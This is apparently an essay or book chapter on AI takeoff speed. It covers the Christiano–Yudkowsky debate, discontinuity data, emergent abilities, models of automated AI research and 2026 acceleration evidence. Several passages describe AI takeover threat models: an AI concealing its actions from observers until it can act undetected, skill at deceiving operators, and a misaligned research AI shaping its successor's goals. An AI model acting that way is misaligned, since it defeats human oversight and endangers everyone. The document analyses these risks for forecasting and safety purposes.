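Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already make the economy grow almost as fast and confer almost as much military power. He concludes that the world will have changed a great deal by the time the incredibly powerful AI arrives, and that nobody will be able to go suddenly from having little power to controlling the world.

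He gives a financial reason to expect people to build the weaker version. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Its owners would have made enormous profits in those six months, and investors don't usually pass up profits that large.

Christiano thinks apparent exceptions to gradual progress come from neglected fields. AlphaGo leapt ahead of earlier Go programs because a large laboratory took over a problem where individual programmers had been leading the work. He expects an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars to have found most of the cheap improvements. He made this argument to Yudkowsky in a September 2021 online chat, which they published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He added that his expectations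 would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but it existed only an hour earlier. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before it, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the plane that followed them.

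Some thresholds depend on the AI's surroundings rather than its design. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has strong reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that is perhaps only slightly more skilled, and can hide everything, can act. This is the waiting AI of the single-attempt argument. Even if its ability rose smoothly, observers would see no change in its behavior until a disaster.

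Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep the weaker systems from having much effect. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He thought a company might have the technology for a truly self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no year of explosive growth before then.

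### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls our "brain tech", but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear power plants. A fairly small change to an ape brain therefore produced a huge range of abilities at once.

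Christiano had anticipated this. Evolution did not select for scientific ability, so easy improvements in it went unmade for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and would make any easy change that greatly increased their usefulness. Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, its sales leap from nearly nothing to millions. Few companies that care about profit make this mistake.

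Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows what is possible. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small step led from a narrow mind to a very general one, and he argued that AI developers might come across a similar step before less general systems have had time to transform the economy.

Both points are right, but Christiano's is the better guide to what we should expect. A steep step could exist without developers reaching it late, all at once and with vast computing power ready to exploit it. But his answer works best for abilities that customers pay for. No company sells an AI's skill at deceiving its operators or at judging when a rebellion would succeed. Such skills could grow as a by-product of something else, as scientific ability did in apes, without anyone measuring them.

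### Odds, and a bet

Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. He has put the chance that his prediction fails at about 30%, and the chance of the stranger world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%. Alexander reports that the chance given to Christiano's prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus fell by about four points after the debate, to 69%, almost the same as Christiano's own figure. In a small survey of readers, the median answer also moved towards Yudkowsky, from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

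Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding something to bet on, because both expected steady growth up to the point where Yudkowsky thought AI would suddenly kill everyone. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems.

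Taken at face value, the result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, which is only weak evidence. It is better evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics than about whether it would improve suddenly. Google DeepMind's entry had reached the silver standard the year before, one point short of gold.

### How often technologies have jumped

Grace (2018) published *Will AI see sudden progress?*, a collection of reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI, on the same day that Christiano's essay appeared. She found none of the reasons very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her. She also thought someone could take over the world without a sudden change in anything, but that this was less likely.

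One way to make progress on this dispute is to ask how often other technologies have improved in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

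*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and fifteen contained a large one. Fourteen jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. Each of these events advanced some measure of progress by more than another century on the old trend would have.

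The largest jumps included nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed. In computing, by contrast, ratings of the best chess program had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks, was not a jump of that size in error rates either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

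This evidence doesn't strongly support either side. AI Impacts picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so the 32% that had a large and robust one is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, which favours Christiano. But whether a technology shows a jump depends heavily on what one measures. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar, and the first matters more to people in a city under attack.

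Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If some AI ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump means a thousandfold improvement over the trend. A thirtyfold improvement overnight would equal only about five years of progress, so AI Impacts' method would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity, though it would be a safety emergency.

### Did language models gain skills suddenly?

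For a while, language models seemed to provide evidence of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters began to manage it.

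Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way the tests were scored had produced many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the expected score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
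|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise gradually while the right-hand one seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

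Later work has restored part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to climb, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. So some thresholds are real, even though the loss itself improves smoothly. More recently, Epoch AI found that one 2026 model was months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

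A smaller version of this dispute came up before either of the first two papers. In a 2021 comment on the debate, which Alexander quotes, the blogger Gwern pointed out that researchers could draw the smooth curve for text prediction without knowing which point on it would make a model useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and asked what use it was to predict gradual change in a number that nobody could translate into abilities that matter. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky chose.

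Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. A plan with a hundred steps, all of which must work, succeeds less than 1% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real plans allow for retries and repairs, so the rise would usually be gentler. Tests that give partial credit would not remove the threshold, but they would reveal it in advance, which makes them very valuable to anyone hoping for a warning.

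### Time spent in the human range

Christiano told Yudkowsky in their 2021 chat that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, while Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that it would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Christiano expected AI's impact to double in about a year, rather than a few weeks, once its output matched that of humans.

Chess programs passed through the human range slowly, taking decades to get from the level of a decent amateur to that of the world champion. AI has progressed much faster at forecasting. Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions about future events. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small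 in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points in spring 2025.

The bots therefore closed most of their remaining gap with the professionals in about a year. This fits Christiano's guess of a year or so fairly well. It is too slow to match a prediction that AI would pass through the human range in days, and much faster than a prediction based on chess. But professionals are near the top of the human range, so bots must have entered that range earlier, and the comparison does not show how long they took to cross all of it. A tie also does not show how quickly they will pull ahead, which is what Yudkowsky most wanted to know.

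Even a year gives institutions little time to respond. If an organisation had decided in early 2025 to rely on human forecasters because they were clearly better, that decision would have been out of date before the second annual review after it.

### What economic growth can and cannot show

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had searched for the historical precedents, thinks Christiano was wrong to measure takeoff by economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome. He thought this could come well before or well after growth accelerates, but would probably come before. An AI might seize control of key systems while the economy was still growing at 3%, and people could build a weapon without first doubling world output.

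Economic output is also a poor measure of some kinds of progress. If half of all spending goes on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and other prices stay the same, the same basket of goods costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over 50%, so a much larger technological advance makes little economic difference.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the same problem, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. AI can grow steadily for years while it is too small to noticeably affect the total, and then overtake the rest of the economy in a short time. A reply to the post explains when Christiano's prediction would still hold in this case. Suppose AI output adds to human output, which stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

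| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output doubles in the fifth year. It almost doubles over the previous four years, and a little growth in human output completes that doubling, so Christiano's prediction narrowly comes true. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 12.5. Total output would have risen by about an eighth in the four years before, so the prediction would fail even though AI had grown smoothly. The test measures how fast AI grows and provides little evidence about whether it jumps.

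In 2026 the world economy was growing by about 3% a year, far below 19%. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He expected the construction to rank among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

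Each man predicted some of what has happened. Christiano predicted vast investment in AI before the end, which Yudkowsky doubted because he expected regulation to limit profits. Yudkowsky predicted that AI could become very impressive while total output stayed on its old path, and so far output has. Christiano could still be right about growth, because the acceleration he expects may not have started. In the table above, growth is still 2% just three years before the economy begins to double within a single year.

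Growth of about 3% in both 2025 and 2026 would make Christiano's prediction harder to reconcile with short forecasts. If world output began its first one-year doubling in January 2029, a four-year doubling could have finished by then only if output had doubled since January 2025. That would require growth of about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028. Someone who expects explosive growth that soon should probably expect Christiano to lose by his own test, even if no AI ever jumps above its trend.

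### Whether slower is safer

People often assume that a slow takeoff would be safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this view, partly on the ground that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, because researchers would have powerful systems to study by then and governments would have a reason to pay attention.

But the intermediate systems may be dangerous themselves. Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, thought Christiano's world might be more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because "dumb, boring" systems might kill everyone before a self-improving one could. Christiano's own later failure scenarios include a gradual loss of human influence, which would depend more on time than on a sudden jump in capabilities.

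A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Let the intermediate period last either two years or ten. At the end of it comes a final step to superintelligence, with a 30% risk of existential catastrophe after the short period and 20% after the long one, because people have had longer to prepare. Every year on the way carries its own risk r of an equally permanent disaster. If the period lasts T years and the final risk is f, then:

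total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ × (1 − f)

| Yearly risk on the way | Two years, then a 30% risk | Ten years, then a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 28% |
| 3% | 34% | 41% |

If the yearly risk is 1%, the slower path is a little safer. At 3% it is clearly more dangerous, because eight more years of exposure add more risk than the better preparation removes. The two paths are equally risky at about 1.7% a year, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk to within a percentage point or two.

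The yearly risk, r, includes only permanent disasters. A pandemic from which humanity recovered would not count, and it might lower the later risk by serving as a warning. The reduction in the final risk, f, is just as uncertain. It depends on people using the extra years to learn how to control stronger systems, and they could spend those years racing each other instead. At a yearly risk of 3%, the ten years would have to lower the final risk from 30% to about 11% to break even.

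## Automated AI research as a route to a sudden jump

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence depends partly on who does AI research. If AI systems take it over, a decade of progress might take only a year or two, and people would lose most of the time they would have had to learn from weaker systems.

### The loop, from Good to the present

Good's argument of 1965 began with a machine that surpassed people at everything. The version that AI companies discuss today could start earlier, because it requires only AI that is good at AI research. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, note that the reasoning works for any ability that feeds its own growth, whether or not we call it intelligence. The loop has four steps:

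1. A company trains a model and runs many copies of it as researchers.
2. The copies propose changes to the training methods, write the code, run experiments and study the results.
3. The company trains its next model with the changes that worked. The same chips now yield a more capable model, or an equally capable one that costs less to run.
4. The company puts the new model to work on research, and the cycle repeats with better or more numerous researchers.

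The automated research loop can run even if no system rewrites itself and people approve every training run. It doesn't need new chips either. A chip factory takes years to build, while a company can adopt a better training method in days. Slow adoption limits AI's effects elsewhere in the economy, but it is less of an obstacle here because the company that builds the model is also its first user.

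### When the loop runs away

AI researchers add effort, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. A standard growth model from economics weighs these two effects against each other:

growth rate of software = Rᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

S is the software level, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and R is the research input. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of improvement, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

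While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If it grows steadily, software settles into steady growth too, with a/b doublings for every doubling of research input. This ratio is called r. Once AI does the research, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The formula becomes:

growth rate of software = Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

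If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. With b set to 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.3, that is about 0.81 times as long, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite, at about 5.3 times the length of the first (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), and the model's software level reaches infinity by then. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

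Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 months | 19 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 | 2.4 months | 2 weeks | 14 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. In the bottom row, the model reaches infinity after 16 months. That cannot happen in reality, so r would have to fall below 1 as software approached its limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

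Progress can still come in a burst when r is below 1. If software had been doubling once a year under human researchers, its first five doublings in the top row would take two years instead of five. Software improves smoothly in every row, so none contains a discontinuity in the strict sense. But someone who had projected one doubling a year would see ten years of progress in 14 months in the bottom row, and might find it hard to distinguish that from a jump.

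### Estimates of r and Davidson's model

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and at 0.4 it takes 1.5 times as long. The range therefore includes both a loop that keeps speeding up and one that soon fades. Estimating r is hard partly because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which obscures how much of the progress came from each.

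Davidson had earlier built a larger model of takeoff, described in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Its main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first.

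The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. Davidson ran it many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. He expected the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with about a 25% chance that it would take less than one. He thought superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later.

Progress is so fast in the model because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In one rough calculation, Davidson assumed that 20,000 good researchers currently double the quality of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that by the time human-level AI arrived, a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company that had spent four months training such an AI could use a tenth of the same chips to run about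 100 million copies. Together, the copies would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed a month.

That calculation assumes 100 million researchers can usefully work at once. Alexander found that most changes to the model's settings changed when the explosion happened but didn't prevent it. He could prevent it by making extra researchers almost useless or bottlenecks extremely severe, but he thought neither setting matched what economists observe. However, the model's own "conservative" settings also prevented the explosion, even after he returned those two values to normal.

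### Chips and experiments

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A large training run takes months however many researchers are waiting for it. Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a number called ρ (rho), which measures how well a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one:

research output = (½ × labourᵖ + ½ × chipsᵖ)^(1/ρ), where the small p stands for ρ

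The equal weights are an assumption. When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to the square root of the product of labour and chips, so more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, scarce chips cap output. Davidson used −0.5, the value he thought fitted the most similar cases in economics. The table shows what happens if research labour grows while the supply of chips stays fixed.

| Research labour | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.5 |
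|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 4.0 times |

With ρ at −0.5, a million times as much labour produces barely more research than a hundred times as much.

Even the milder case can keep the loop from accelerating. Suppose *r* was 1.3 while researchers and chips grew together. If only labour grows after that, output rises with the square root of labour, which halves *a* and lowers *r* to 0.65, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

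Better software may loosen this limit, because it also reduces the number of chips each experiment needs. If an experiment that needed a thousand chips now needs five hundred, the company has in effect doubled its supply, and r could return to 1.3. This works only if small experiments reliably show what will help in the largest models. AI researchers might also become better at choosing experiments and waste fewer chips. I. J. Good had no need to consider these limits on experiments, but the case for a runaway now depends on them at least as much as on how clever the AI researchers are.

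### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did at least a collaborator's share in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

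IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

The 26% figure measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude finished its 26% of tasks instantly, the rest went no faster, and all tasks had previously taken equal time, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. The true factor could be much higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower if people spend much of their time checking Claude's work. The figure also depends on Claude's rating of its own role, and the tasks Claude leads may matter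 less than the others.

OpenAI instead measured how often its agents succeeded at research tasks. In October 2026 they completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

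A hypothetical example shows how these success rates would affect a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes fifteen minutes, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At a 46% success rate, the task takes 1.9 hours on average, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. The researcher would work 3.4 times as fast at 79%, but only 1.2 times as fast at 25%. The tasks agents are worst at would soon take up most of the researcher's day.

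The 46% covers only the tasks that people chose to hand over, and they presumably kept back many that they expected an agent to get wrong. It also leaves out work that takes weeks and the choice of what to study. OpenAI announced in September, in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that people still set its research priorities, and that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

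### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Neither company's figures show whether AI is improving faster as a result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study of this question at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

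The doubling comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks as well, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.

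Causes other than automated research, such as new techniques, can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR thought that other causes had probably played a larger role than AI assistance in late 2025.

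Doubling the pace of AI progress would require far more than doubling research labour, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI capability depends on both computing power and software. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept to its old trend, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments, so under the square-root formula above, labour would have to rise by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

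A separate estimate by Kwa (2026), who works at METR, is lower than Cotra's. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity, if the quality of the code had not changed. This estimate is a minimum and covers an earlier period and only one kind of help, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's figure.

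METR's result is the best public evidence that the loop has started. It does not show that r is above 1, because at r = 0.7 progress would also speed up when AI first took over the research. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to see whether the pace keeps rising while computing power and staff grow at their old rates. A single doubling, measured over about a year, is not enough evidence to do that.

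### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario of where the loop might lead. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI agents to develop the next. The agents automate coding early in 2027 and surpass the best human AI researchers later that year, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. In one ending, the company and the US government slow down and regain control. In the other, they keep racing against China, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

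Measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Data available by July 2026 raised this figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

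METR's findings then changed the forecasts sharply. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Each of them also gave a probability between 35% and 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

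| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July to December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

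At least three of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automated research. The 2027 date therefore doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop, although getting from there to superintelligence quickly probably would. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can keep the loop accelerating.

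The methods agree more closely than independent evidence would, because most of them depend on figures from Anthropic. Some also extend a trend that is only months old. The full model failed an important test as well. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's findings implied, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why. The model's earlier dates were also sensitive to its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from February, objected that one uncertain parameter could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That note came out before the assessment of Anthropic, so its own date of 2032 may now be too late.

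Paul Christiano has also changed his view. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would be spread over years. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, first circulated in 2022, that we should not expect the loop to produce AI far beyond human level. He thinks the claim that it will is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, which he says its defenders haven't provided.

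One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the growth model already accounts for this through b, and growth still runs away if extra research helps enough. Over that period, research effort on chips doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r for chips was about 5. Chips themselves can't drive a fast loop, though, because factories take too long to build, and r for AI software may be much lower.

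Thorstad also argues that a single slow part of the process can hold back all the others, which is close to Hanson's point that many factors in an economy grow together. This is Thorstad's strongest argument, since a fixed supply of chips could push r below 1. He adds that energy, materials and the size of atoms limit how far hardware can improve. An explosion would have to end at these limits, but it could pass human level first. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows far more energy-efficient thinking than today's data centres achieve.

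His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in playing strength. If the same holds for AI research, a thousandfold improvement in software might produce automated researchers that are only moderately better. This objection applies more to how capable the resulting AI would be than to how fast the feedback loop would run, because the same improvement could also be used to run a thousand times as many researchers without making them any smarter.

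Thorstad also criticises the two best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion. Bostrom's depends on recalcitrance staying low, and Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting this either unconvincing or too weak to support an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would soon lead to AI better than most people, which would lead to AI far beyond them. His argument relies on a "proportionality thesis" that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad says Chalmers gives too little reason to believe it.

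Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence, but find it less far-fetched than it sounds. It only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI far beyond people, and each step could take years of trial and error. The deeper problem they raise is that we may be able to rank minds by intelligence without being able to say that one is 10% more intelligent than another. If so, "proportionate" has no meaning here. This also weakens Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows only linearly, which needs a numerical scale too. The growth model avoids the problem by measuring how much AI work a set of chips can do, but we can't tell from that measure when the result counts as superintelligence.

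The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AIs might not want to improve themselves, because an AI that couldn't control its successor's goals would have reason to see the successor as a threat. That reluctance could slow a self-improvement loop that AIs ran for their own purposes, but it would matter less while companies decide when to train the next model.

The rapid growth in AI capabilities has sped up, probably in part because of AI assistance, although Thorstad expected it to level off soon. His doubts about how long such growth can last are harder to dismiss, because they concern a later stage that no company has reached.

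### A shorter approach to the threshold

The loop would shorten the time AI spends below superintelligence, which could make the path either safer or more dangerous, as the exposure calculation in the last section showed. Safety research might speed up too, if companies assigned enough of it to the automated researchers. But many other problems would arrive at the same time. Forethought argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction.

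The systems that drive the loop would be below superintelligence, at least at first. An AI could be the world's best machine-learning researcher and still be mediocre at persuasion or military planning. It might have no chance of defeating humanity but still strongly influence the AI that could. In *AI 2027*, the company's best research AI is misaligned and tries to give its successor goals that suit itself, and people have to decide whether to stop it before the successor exists. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the last good chance to prevent a takeover could come before any AI is capable of one.

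Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met when AI progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to warn of more dangerous systems to come.

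That warning is useful only if it arrives in time. METR published its judgement about the July models in November, after an eleven-week investigation. In the r = 1.3 example above, software that had already doubled seven times would double five more times in eleven weeks.

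## AI as Normal Technology and the case against a superintelligence threshold

People who make arguments about the research loop usually assume that a far more capable AI would soon have far larger effects on the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject that assumption. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. Unlike David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could improve itself far past human level, they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and say their argument would hold however much AI research sped up. Two weeks after the essay, they published a post subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts" in the newsletter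 they later named after the essay.

### From invention to adoption

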